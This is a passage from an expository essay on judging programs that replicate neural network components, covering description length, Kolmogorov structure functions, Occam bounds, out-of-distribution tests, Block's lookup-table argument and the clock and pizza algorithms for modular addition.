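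The result for the plain sum depends on how the corrections are encoded. Naming each of the 45 inputs separately wastes bits, because the order of the list doesn't matter. Naming the whole set at once takes $\log_2 \binom{100}{45}$, or about 96 bits, instead of 299. Adding 7 bits for the number of corrections, 149 for the right digits and 24 for the program gives 276 bits, which is less than the table. The plain sum returns a two-digit number in exactly the cases where it is wrong, so the number and positions of the corrections don't need to be encoded, which reduces the total to 173 bits. Each right answer is also the last digit of the wrong one, so a short rule can replace the remaining list, and the program with this rule is equivalent to the remainder formula. A long list of corrections can therefore mean that the program is poor, but it can also mean that the encoding misses a regularity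 in the corrections.

Grünwald raises the same worry about $L(H)$. The same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and a short one in another, so the choice between hypotheses risks becoming arbitrary. In practice, statisticians choose beforehand a restricted way of writing hypotheses in which they can find the shortest description, such as polynomials with coefficients of a stated precision.

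The rotation program, which moves around a clock face with ten marks, has about 135 characters without its spaces. That is 1,080 bits, more than three times as many as the table. A one-line version, `max(range(10),key=lambda d:cos(pi/5*(a+b-d)))`, takes 360 bits, which is still more than the table. Yet Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that do something similar. On a bigger problem, the rotation program would be much shorter than the table. If $a$ and $b$ can be any whole numbers from 0 to 99 and the component still returns the last digit of the sum, the table has 10,000 entries and takes 33,219 bits, while the rotation program works unchanged. The program is more than a table even for the original problem, but 100 inputs are too few for the bit count to show it. The remainder formula is the shortest program at either size, so a researcher who judged programs by length alone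 would miss that a network uses circles.

### Separating the rule from the accidents

A real component is likely to follow a rule on most inputs and depart from it on a few. The two-part code gives a total number of bits for such a component, but it doesn't show which bits describe the rule. Kolmogorov proposed a way to identify them in 1974. Vereshchagin and Vitányi later worked it out in full in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

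In Kolmogorov's proposal, a model of a string $x$ is a finite set $S$ of strings that includes $x$. One can think of the set as a description that leaves some things about $x$ open. To get from the set back to $x$, one has to give the position of $x$ in a list of the members, and this takes $\log_2 |S|$ bits, where $|S|$ is the number of members. The structure function of $x$ is

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min \{ \log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha \}.$$

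It gives the smallest number of bits that a model with a complexity of at most $\alpha$ bits can leave unspecified.

Suppose the digit component gives the wrong answer on ten of its 100 inputs, and neither those inputs nor the wrong answers follow any pattern. The table below shows three models of its outputs, using the same kind of count as before in place of $K$.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits left open | Total |
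| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any 100 digits | about 0 | 332 | 332 |
| The formula with any ten errors | 71 | 76 | 147 |
| The formula with these ten errors | 147 | 0 | 147 |

The middle model uses 71 bits, 64 for the formula and 7 for the number of errors. It doesn't specify which ten inputs the formula gets wrong or what the component returns for them. Those 71 bits reduce the unspecified part by 256 bits. After that, specifying where one error occurs adds a few bits to the model and removes the same number from the unspecified part. The structure function therefore falls steeply while the added bits describe the rule, and by one bit for each added bit once only the errors are left to describe.

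A model is a sufficient statistic for $x$ if its two parts together are about as short as the shortest program for $x$. (Strictly, the term refers to the shortest program for the set.) The last two rows both qualify. The final row is a set whose only member is the data itself, and Gács, Tromp and Vitányi point out in *Algorithmic Statistics* that such a set qualifies for any data. Its perfect fit is no sign of a regularity, because a set of this kind would fit 100 random digits just as well. Since the two rows have equal totals, MDL does not favor the middle row. We therefore also require the sufficient statistic with the shortest description, called the minimal sufficient statistic. Here that is the formula with any ten errors, which assigns 71 bits to the rule and the other 76 to accident.

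Length is only part of what is wrong with a lookup table. The last row is much shorter than a table of 332 bits, but it still records the errors as facts about the component, like everything else, so it doesn't isolate the part of the behaviour that follows a rule.

A model can also be a function instead of a set, which is closer to what a replica is. A description then consists of a function $f$ and an input $d$ with $f(d) = x$. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* defines the sophistication of $x$ as the complexity of the simplest $f$ for which $f$ and $d$ together are as short as the shortest program for $x$. The function must be total, meaning it returns an answer for every input. Otherwise, $f$ could be an interpreter for a programming language, and $d$ could be the program that prints $x$. The same interpreter would work for every $x$, so every string would have a sophistication of about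 zero. An interpreter is not total, because some programs run forever and it returns nothing for those.

A replica may be only ten lines of Python that load a file of stored answers. Its description length $L(H)$ has to include that file as well as the code, because the file contains all the information.

### Vereshchagin's criticism

Gács and colleagues compare the division into rule and accident to looking at a painting, where the image, the brush strokes or something finer may matter, depending on the viewer's interest. They wanted a mathematical condition that forces a sensible division. Vereshchagin (2010), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, argued that the minimal sufficient statistic doesn't always give such a division.

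Vereshchagin's main objection is that a sufficient statistic only has to be about as short as the shortest program, so somebody has to decide how many extra bits to tolerate. For some strings, the minimal model depends heavily on this choice. He constructed a string of 20,000 bits, with a complexity of about 10,000, for which each extra bit of tolerance shortens the minimal model by roughly 100 bits, ignoring smaller terms. Tolerating 50 extra bits, half a percent of the string's complexity, cuts the model roughly in half. There is then little reason to call any particular model the regular part of the string. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) describes a similar instability in sophistication.

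Vereshchagin also found that a minimal sufficient statistic may not be a cleaned-up version of the data. For a string made of a meaningful part $y$ followed by random bits, the natural model is the set of all strings of that length that start with $y$, which keeps $y$ and leaves out the noise. For certain strings $y$, he added many unrelated strings to this set and got another model of about the same size and complexity. This second model meets the definition of a minimal sufficient statistic just as well.

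He proposed to accept a model only if a short total program can produce it from the data. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016), this is nearly the same as requiring the model to be one class in a simple division of strings into non-overlapping classes. The condition helps with the second problem, but there are "strange" strings whose best models all fail it. Vereshchagin and Shen describe the whole field as more theoretical than practical. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) explains that even approximating sophistication requires two searches at once, one over models and one over ways to specify the data given each model.

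The problem of tolerance also affects replicas, even though nobody is going to compute the sophistication of an attention head. The imaginary head described earlier attends to the first token except at repeated names, which make up one token in twenty. A researcher who considers the first-token program's score of 90% good enough will treat the head's behaviour on names as noise.

With a two-part code, this decision depends on the amount of data. Suppose that each story has 200 tokens, so that the program is wrong at ten of them. Each correction has to name a token and the earlier token it attends to, which takes roughly 14 bits, so the corrections take about 140 bits per story. If the rule for names takes another 200 characters of code, or 1,600 bits, it saves more bits than it adds after 12 stories. Over a few hundred stories, leaving it out would make the total description much longer.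 Description length is a better guide here than the match score, which stays at 90% however many stories there are.

The drawback of a minimum description length (MDL) comparison is that it barely penalizes long programs when the dataset is large. On a million tokens, adding 1,250 characters of special cases shortens the total description if they save more than a hundredth of a bit per token. A bit count for a replica therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of inputs.

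Kolmogorov complexity also places no limit on how long a program may run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is one reason it misses what people mean by useful information. The paper discusses AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without any human examples. The trained network is large but has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, and a short program can repeat the training and print the weights. That program reproduces the network exactly, but reading it would not show anyone how the network chooses a move. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is the number of bits in the model part of the shortest two-part description that an observer with limited computing power can use.

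### When the language decides the result

The remainder formula is 268 bits shorter than the table, or about 33 characters. In a language without built-in arithmetic, a programmer would first have to define addition and remainders, which could easily take more than 33 characters. In a language with a one-character command that adds digits and takes the remainder, the formula would shrink to almost nothing. A language could even use a single character for the whole table of 100 answers. All of these can be general-purpose languages, and the invariance theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

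*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of language is a problem only for short sequences. It suggests putting existing knowledge in front of the data, so that the combined string is long and the choice of language matters less. Adding more inputs has the same effect. For numbers from 0 to 99, the formula is more than 33,000 bits shorter than the table, and only a language built to favor the table would make the table shorter.

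Comparisons between two short programs are much less reliable. The subtraction program can be written as `a+b-10*(a+b>9)`, which has 14 characters against eight for the remainder formula. This 48-bit difference arises because Python has a symbol for remainders, and it is not evidence that the component is more likely to compute a remainder. Even with the language fixed, one has to choose how to store the program's text. Yoran and colleagues compressed some programs with gzip, a file compressor, and encoded others with a scheme designed for their own small language. They report that this choice was an important factor in the overall results. A lead of a few dozen bits is therefore poor evidence for one program over another, but a lead that keeps growing as one adds inputs is hard to attribute to the language.

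### The length of borrowed code

Many programs Claude could write for attention heads would use spaCy's parser, which was trained on a large amount of annotated text. The length of such a program, excluding the library, is only an upper bound on the conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given the library $y$ as input.

The part left out of the count can be far larger than everything else. A 10-megabyte parser contains 80 million bits, while the query and key matrices of one head in GPT-2 small hold 98,304 numbers, or about 1.6 million bits at 16 bits each. If the parser served to explain only that head, the explanation would be about 50 times as long as those weights. This comparison is slightly unfair to the program, which starts from raw text, while the head also relies on the layers before it. Yoran and colleagues face the same issue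 when they use a language model as a compressor. Decompressing the result requires the model, but they leave its weights out of the count and say so.

Whether borrowing is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone who already understands English grammar learns something from being told that a head links verbs to their objects, and it would be odd to count the grammar toward the explanation's complexity every time. But the definition of conditional complexity doesn't prevent abuse. If the library contained a function that ran the original head, a one-line program would match the head perfectly and explain nothing. Borrowing spaCy is much more reasonable, because its developers built it for other purposes and without reference to the head. But spaCy is still a trained model, so a program that relies on its parses describes one network partly in terms of another that nobody has explained either.

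Hayes and colleagues also share programs between heads. Naming one of the 1,664 programs in the full library takes $\log_2 1664$, or about 11 bits, and naming one from a single model's library takes between 7 and 9.5 bits. A full description of a head has to include the library as well as this index.

Claude and the other model used produced about 3.5 million tokens of output for fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, or around 900 tokens each. At three characters per token and eight bits per character, that makes roughly 20,000 bits per program, though some of it may be comments, and a good compressor would shrink it a lot. If each of GPT-2's 144 heads needed a different program, sharing a library would not reduce the 20,000 bits needed per head. If ten programs were enough for all 144 heads, each head's share would fall to about 1,400 bits, plus 3.3 bits to identify which of the ten applies.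 That would be a real discovery about GPT-2, because it would mean that the heads have a great deal in common. So the number of different programs that the best matches use matters more than the size of the library, and a researcher who wanted a short description would look for the smallest set that still fits.

### What a fair count would include

For a single replica, the count should start with the length of the program's text, including any stored constants, word lists and files, in an encoding chosen before anyone looks at the results. If the program comes from a shared library, the count should instead start with its index in the library plus a share of the library's length. The count should also either include a share of any outside software, such as spaCy, or be reported as conditional on that software, so that readers don't mistake it for the length of a program written from scratch.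 An 80-million-bit parser divided among all 1,664 heads would add about 48,000 bits per head, more than the estimated length of the program itself.

The digit example also left out the bits needed to describe how a real network's vectors encode digits, because it assumed that someone had already worked out the encoding. A very flexible translation from vectors to digits could do much of the component's computation, and we would then credit a short program with work that happens in the translation.

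Corrections are harder to count for attention patterns than for digits, because the weights are real numbers. The researcher has to choose a precision, and need not record the tenth decimal place if the model works equally well without it. The researcher also has to turn the program's output into a code. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, the standard choice is $L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, which is infinite if the hypothesis gives zero probability to something that happens. A program that puts all its weight on the first token would therefore fail completely as soon as the head attended to any other token. To avoid this, the program would have to spread a little weight over the other tokens, and $L(H)$ would have to include that amount.

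The alternative is to count the bits in the model's predictions. A 16% increase in perplexity means that encoding each token of text with the altered model takes about 0.21 more bits. The natural baseline for a program is then to delete the head instead of replacing it. Hayes and colleagues tested this by deleting heads in the same order in which they had replaced them. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Over that range, the programs took thousands of bits to describe and predicted the text no better than deletion did. Hayes and colleagues suggest that these heads are mostly attention sinks whose contribution the model can almost do without.

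## Will a program that fits the examples hold on new inputs?

A bit count compares programs on outputs that a researcher has already recorded. Predicting unrecorded outputs is harder, and it is the central problem of program induction. In program induction, a researcher supplies example inputs with their outputs, and an algorithm or a language model searches for a program that returns all of those outputs. Writing a replica from a component's recorded behaviour is one case of this.

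### Many programs fit the same examples

Suppose a researcher has seen the digit component's answers for 99 of the 100 pairs, all except 9 and 9. The remainder formula `(a+b)%10` fits them, and so does this program:

```python
(a+b)%10 if a*b<81 else 3
```

The two differ only on 9 and 9, where the formula returns 8 and the longer program returns 3. The longer program would still fit the examples if it returned any other digit there. Such a program can be written for any component and any untested input, so the examples alone can never determine the output on a new input. The same problem arises in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), where AI agents write a Python model of an unfamiliar game. The agents check the model by replaying the moves they have recorded, and a pass shows only that the model agrees with those moves.

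Choosing between programs that fit therefore needs a further principle. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed one based on length. In its simplest form, a program of $\ell$ bits gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict a new output, one discards the programs that contradict the examples, then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that give each answer. The program with the exception has 25 characters and the formula has eight. At eight bits per character, that is a difference of 136 bits, so the longer program's weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{136}$. Eight other programs of the same length give the other wrong digits, but the formula's answer of 8 still has far more weight than all nine wrong answers combined.

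The full sum is uncomputable, for much the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is. The weights in the sum are also based on the assumption that short rules are common, which may not hold for a neural network.

### How many examples a short program needs

Without relying on that expectation, Blumer and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the examples is also an efficient method for learning to predict. A textbook chapter by Kearns and Vazirani, also called *Occam's Razor*, gives the proof in a few lines.

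Call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, counting each input by how often it occurs. A bad program gets one random input right with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and it gets $m$ independent inputs right with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $2^L$ programs of $L$ bits. The chance that at least one bad program among them fits all $m$ examples is thus at most

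$$2^L(1-\varepsilon)^m \le 2^L e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(L\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. This is the Occam bound. The following table gives the number of examples for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$:

| Program | Bits | Examples needed |
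| --- | --- | --- |
| Remainder formula, digits 0 to 9 | 64 | about 980 |
| Lookup table, digits 0 to 9 | 332 | about 4,700 |
| Remainder formula, numbers 0 to 99 | 64 | about 980 |
| Lookup table, numbers 0 to 99 | 33,219 | about 460,600 |

For single digits, the bound is very loose. There are only 100 pairs, and after 980 uniformly random draws the chance of having missed any of them is about half a percent. A researcher who wrote down each answer would have at least 95 of the 100 pairs, with 99% confidence, after about 400 draws, but the bound requires 4,700. The number is so high because the bound has to hold however often each input occurs, and because the proof treats every string of $L$ bits as a separate program that might fit by luck. Most such strings aren't valid Python, and many of the valid ones compute the same thing. The bound becomes useful for numbers up to 99, where 980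 examples are less than a tenth of the 10,000 pairs and a formula that fits them all is probably right on most of the rest.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the proof only needs the candidates to be few, not simple. His example is a researcher who numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number has the form $p^{p^p}$, where $p$ is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Nearly all of these rules are very long, but there are so few of them that one that fits the examples is just as trustworthy as a short one. I think he is right, and it matters for replicas because language models write long programs. A program of 20,000 bits, the rough estimate for one of Claude's attention programs, would need about 277,000 examples by the formula above. But Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates, and picking one out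 of 4,000 takes only 12 bits, so about 250 examples would be enough, provided that Claude had not seen them when it wrote the programs.

### When the sample is too narrow

The bound assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the program will later have to handle. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) also lists noiseless samples as a condition of this setting.

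Suppose the sample contains only digit pairs with sums below 10. The plain sum `a+b` fits all of them and takes 24 bits, against 64 for the remainder formula, so Solomonoff's weighting gives it $2^{40}$ times the weight, or about a trillion times. The Occam bound is satisfied after 425 examples, and it correctly guarantees that the plain sum will do well on further pairs with sums below 10. But the plain sum is wrong on all 45 other pairs, and collecting a million more examples in the same way would only make the researcher more confident in it. A short program that fits many examples is unlikely to have done so by luck, but this sample leaves out every pair on which the two programs differ. Baeumel and colleagues used a real sample of this kind, made up of addition problems without carries.

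Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, call a program a shortcut if it fits the training examples but is shorter than the intended rule. In one of their examples, the intended rule accepts any string made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training set contains all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A program that stores those two strings can be shorter than one that counts, so a preference for short programs may lead to choosing the one that stores them, which wrongly rejects 000111.

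Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit. Some networks were given the whole written-out calculation at every step, while others were given only the current subproblem. The calculations in training had at most 595 tokens. On new calculations within that limit, both kinds of network were at least 99.6% accurate. On calculations 25–50% longer, accuracy fell to 24.5% for the networks given the whole calculation but stayed at 99.3% for the others. Beyond twice the limit, the networks given the whole calculation scored between 6% and 11%, about the same as guessing a digit.

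The paper attributes the collapse to shortcuts, such as copying a number from elsewhere in the calculation that happened to equal the answer in training. Part of the collapse may instead be due to input length, since the networks that read everything had to handle inputs longer than any in training, while the networks that read less mostly did not. When the calculations became so long that some subproblems also exceeded their training length, the networks that read less dropped to 76.4%.

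### What happens with real networks

The component that a replica copies may itself handle new inputs badly. The replica still has to predict what the component does, including its mistakes.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this with simplified attention heads instead of programs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The networks predicted closing brackets perfectly on familiar kinds of string, almost perfectly on arrangements they had not seen, and correctly about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

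The researchers then simplified the second layer's only head by compressing its queries and keys to a few dimensions, chosen using 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar strings. It deviated considerably on unseen arrangements, so anyone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated the network. A different simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token. This version matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. That might be welcome as an engineering change, but it fails as an explanation because it predicts successes where the network makes errors.

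The compressed heads also did worse on unfamiliar text in larger networks trained to complete Java code. The worst case was a head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the text. When predicting repeated words, the network with this head compressed matched the original 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in programming languages it had not been trained on. The gaps were small for spaces and keywords, which a network can often guess from nearby text, so an average over all characters would hide much of the difference. These are small networks from 2023. The simplifications are cruder than a good program, but they were fitted to examples in the same way that a replica is.

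In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether looking inside a network helps predict how it will handle new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on such data.

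The researchers then gave the networks 1,000 strings like `())(`, which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't properly nested. On these, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule would, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule would. Another 18 seemed to depend only on the first bracket. One short program could match all 270 networks almost perfectly on the original data and still be badly wrong about many of them on the new strings.

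The 18 networks that relied on the first bracket pose the most troubling problem for writing replicas. They can't have used that rule on the original data, because it gets half of the invalid strings wrong. They apparently worked one way on familiar inputs and another way on unfamiliar ones. Even if a program described such a network's steps exactly on familiar data, it would mispredict the network on other data unless it also covered the part that was inactive on the familiar data.

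Attention patterns on familiar data partly predicted how networks would treat new strings. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention at the end of the string distinguished positions where the nesting had gone wrong from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the new strings, but only 68% of the networks that rejected most of them had such a head. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the presence of such a head scored 0.85 at ranking networks that follow the nesting rule above those that don't. A predictor that used only each network's depth, width and training settings scored 0.95, but this fell to 0.54 for combinations of settings it had not seen, while the heads still scored 0.73.

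So we can learn something from internal evidence about how a network handles new inputs that we can't learn from output match. It doesn't follow that the heads carry out the rule. When the researchers flattened the attention in networks with the most common type of these heads, the networks followed the nesting rule *more* closely.

### Does a preference for short code help in practice?

CompressARC is the best-known recent attempt to solve problems by looking for short descriptions. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) applies it to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Liao and Gu look for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, on the assumption that the shortest such program will get that grid right. They can't search all programs,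 so they use a fixed template containing a neural network with 76,000 weights. They train the network from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes, minimising an estimate of the program's length.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while an ordinary image network trained on the same single puzzles solved 0.75%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a system combining several models that scored 94.5% on the public leaderboard, but such systems draw on vast amounts of other data.

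It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from minimising length. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours makes no difference, and they used the training puzzles to improve the design. Their estimate of length also treats the weights' contribution as constant. At 16 bits each, the weights would take about 1.2 million bits, while ten grids of 100 cells in ten colours take about 3,300 bits to write out in full. Under the two-part code described earlier, a lookup table would be far shorter than the program. The result suggests that limiting how much information about a puzzle passes through a well-designed network helps it find the rule, but it is weaker evidence that the shortest program generalises.

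Results from the KoLMogorov Test, in which models must write the shortest program that prints a sequence, are less encouraging. Yoran and colleagues read samples of the correct programs that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B wrote for real audio, text and DNA, and found that more than 95% mostly repeated the input, compared with 20% for sequences made by random synthetic programs. A model they trained on a million synthetic examples wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new synthetic sequences, but for at most 0.1% of the real ones. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would surely do better, although some of the real sequences may have no program much shorter than the sequence itself. A model that writes replicas could have the same weakness if it was trained mostly on tidy, human-made rules.

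People also take shortcuts. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) looked for programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles, by editing a program for the true rule. One typical result always applies the same transformation, where the true rule has to search among eight. The method can't lengthen a program, so the shortness of the results means little by itself. The researchers therefore compared them with programs made in the same way from correct answers.

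### Testing a replica

The easiest check is to run the program on new text of the same kind. If the program was complete before anyone looked at the test examples, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on its length. Ninety correct answers in a row show with 99% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, because a program with a higher error rate would get all ninety right less than 1% of the time. If a researcher uses the test examples to choose the best of 4,000 programs, the number needed rises to the 250 mentioned above.

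Programs for attention heads never match perfectly, so these numbers are too low for them. If each story is scored between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality it takes about 2,700 independent stories to measure the average scores of all 4,000 candidates to within 0.05. The examples have to be whole stories because the tokens within a story aren't independent.

Hayes and colleagues computed their match scores only on children's stories. Computing them on news, legal text and computer code as well would test whether that sample was too narrow, and it would take very little work because the programs already exist.

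It helps to test a program on text where plausible explanations disagree. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model whose choice of grammatical gender has two competing explanations, one based on a person's profession and one on gender directly. Both hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and only unusual inputs, where their predictions differ, can decide between them. Or suppose an attention head looks back at repeated names in children's stories. One program might look for names and another for any uncommon word that has appeared before. The two would agree on most stories but differ on code that uses the variable `tmp_idx` twice.

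Researchers can also construct inputs to break a replica, which is the best way to find rare exceptions. If the digit component goes wrong only on 9 and 9, then 90 random pairs will miss the error about 40% of the time. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) studies how to choose inputs that separate the remaining candidate programs, instead of leaving the choice to a language model's judgement. For a replica, researchers could have a language model write several programs that fit the recorded data, search for inputs on which they disagree, and run the component on those. The candidates must be varied enough, because if they all contain the same mistake, they will agree on the inputs that would reveal it.

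None of these tests covers all the text that a language model might receive. We could test the digit component completely only because we assumed that it receives two digits and nothing else, which leaves 100 possible cases. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends only on a certain part of the input, and a program reads only that part and is right on the training examples, the program stays right whenever the same parts appear in new surroundings. To apply this result to a replica, a researcher would have to show that the component ignores the rest of the text, and recorded outputs can't establish that.

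## Do programs with the same outputs give the same explanation?

The table, remainder, subtraction and rotation programs for the digit component have the same outputs and differ only in how they compute them. If one of them explains the component better than another for reasons other than length, then how a program computes its outputs must matter to the explanation. Philosophers and cognitive scientists were arguing about whether it does long before transformers existed.

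The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and the logic of its overall strategy. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. "It returns the last digit of the sum" describes the digit component at the computational level, and that description fits all four programs. The programs differ at the algorithmic level, which is where Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness.

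Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, made a similar distinction in the 1980s. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also go through the same steps, on the same representations, using the same basic operations. Python takes a remainder in one step with `%`, but a network built from weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions has no such operation. The remainder program therefore can't be strongly equivalent to the component unless someone first spells out how the network takes a remainder.

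Pylyshyn wanted to compare programs with human minds, and one of his main kinds of evidence was how long people take. If a program needs more steps for larger numbers, people who follow the same procedure should take longer over them. A single pass through a transformer can't provide this evidence because it performs the same multiplications whichever digits it receives, so researchers have to find other evidence of the procedure.

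### A machine that converses from a stored table

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant to show that weak equivalence is not enough for intelligence. The machine is designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For an hour-long test, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in that time and in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

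This machine gives a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view Block calls psychologism.

Block calculates that the table would be too large to exist. With $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and 100 sentences in an hour, it would need $10^{1500}$ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is challenging a claim about what intelligence is. McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Copeland and Proudfoot think the table's impossibility saves the test in practice. If Turing meant only that every machine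 that passes in the actual world thinks, a machine that can't exist in the actual world is not a counterexample.

But if we trust the test because no table would fit into a real machine, we are using the conversation as evidence about how the machine works, specifically that it does something other than look up answers. Block makes this point against a proposal to define intelligence as giving sensible responses without an exponential explosion of search. The condition about search restricts how the machine works, so anyone who adds it has already accepted psychologism.

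The argument from size can rule out a full table for an attention head, but not for the digit component, where a table of 100 digits would easily fit. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, while the query and key matrices of one head take up about 1.6 million bits. The head can't store a separate, arbitrary answer for each pair, even at one bit per answer, so it must rely on some regularity. Size doesn't help in choosing between the remainder and rotation programs, since both are small.

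McDermott disputes Block's conclusion on different grounds. Suppose cognitive science produces a program that models a human mind. Automatic rules for transforming programs could turn it into Block's table by working out every reply in advance. McDermott argues that we should then attribute to the table whatever mental states we attribute to the original program, since the table is only an optimised version of it. Someone could make the digit table the same way, by running the rotation program on all 100 pairs and storing the results. Whether or not McDermott is right about minds, the finished table no longer contains the rotation program's steps, and the remainder program would have produced an identical table.

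Another critic in *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. The question about explanation doesn't depend on who is right about intelligence. Block also imagines Martians who behave just like humans but whose psychology works on different principles, and he is willing to call them intelligent. A theory of human psychology might predict everything these Martians do and still be wrong about how they do it.

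### Two ways to add on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition provide a real case. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, as the digit component does with $p = 10$. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer trained on this task had learned to place the numbers on circles and add their angles, much like the rotation program. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found that similar networks often use a different one, which they named the pizza.

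The pizza procedure also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points. On the circle of ten marks, 7 and 5 are at 252 and 180 degrees. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 216 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees, the mark for 2. For 1 and 1, the midpoint is at 36 degrees, and doubling gives 72 degrees again. The two midpoints are in opposite directions from the centre, so they lie on one straight line through it, as do the midpoints of all other pairs with the answer 2. Each answer has its own line, and the regions nearest to the lines look like slices of a pizza.

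In general, let $\theta_n = 2\pi k n/p$ be the angle of the number $n$ on a circle where each step forward turns by $k$ marks. The midpoint of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right).$$

The part in brackets gives the direction, and the factor in front gives the distance from the centre. For 7 and 5 the distance is about 0.81. For 7 and 2 it is zero, because these digits are opposite each other, and a point at the centre has no direction to double. On a single circle of ten, the pizza procedure therefore cannot give an answer for the ten pairs whose digits differ by 5. Zhong and colleagues used $p = 59$, an odd number, so no two numbers are exactly opposite. Some are nearly opposite, and the networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$, since two numbers that are almost opposite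 on one circle are usually closer together on another.

The two procedures give each candidate answer $c$ a different score:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

Both scores are highest for the right answer, as long as the extra factor isn't zero. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which a feedforward block can easily compute. Absolute values can be used to double an angle $t$ because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

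Zhong and colleagues examined two one-layer transformers that both add correctly. One has ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always get the same weight. These are the measures that separated them:

| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

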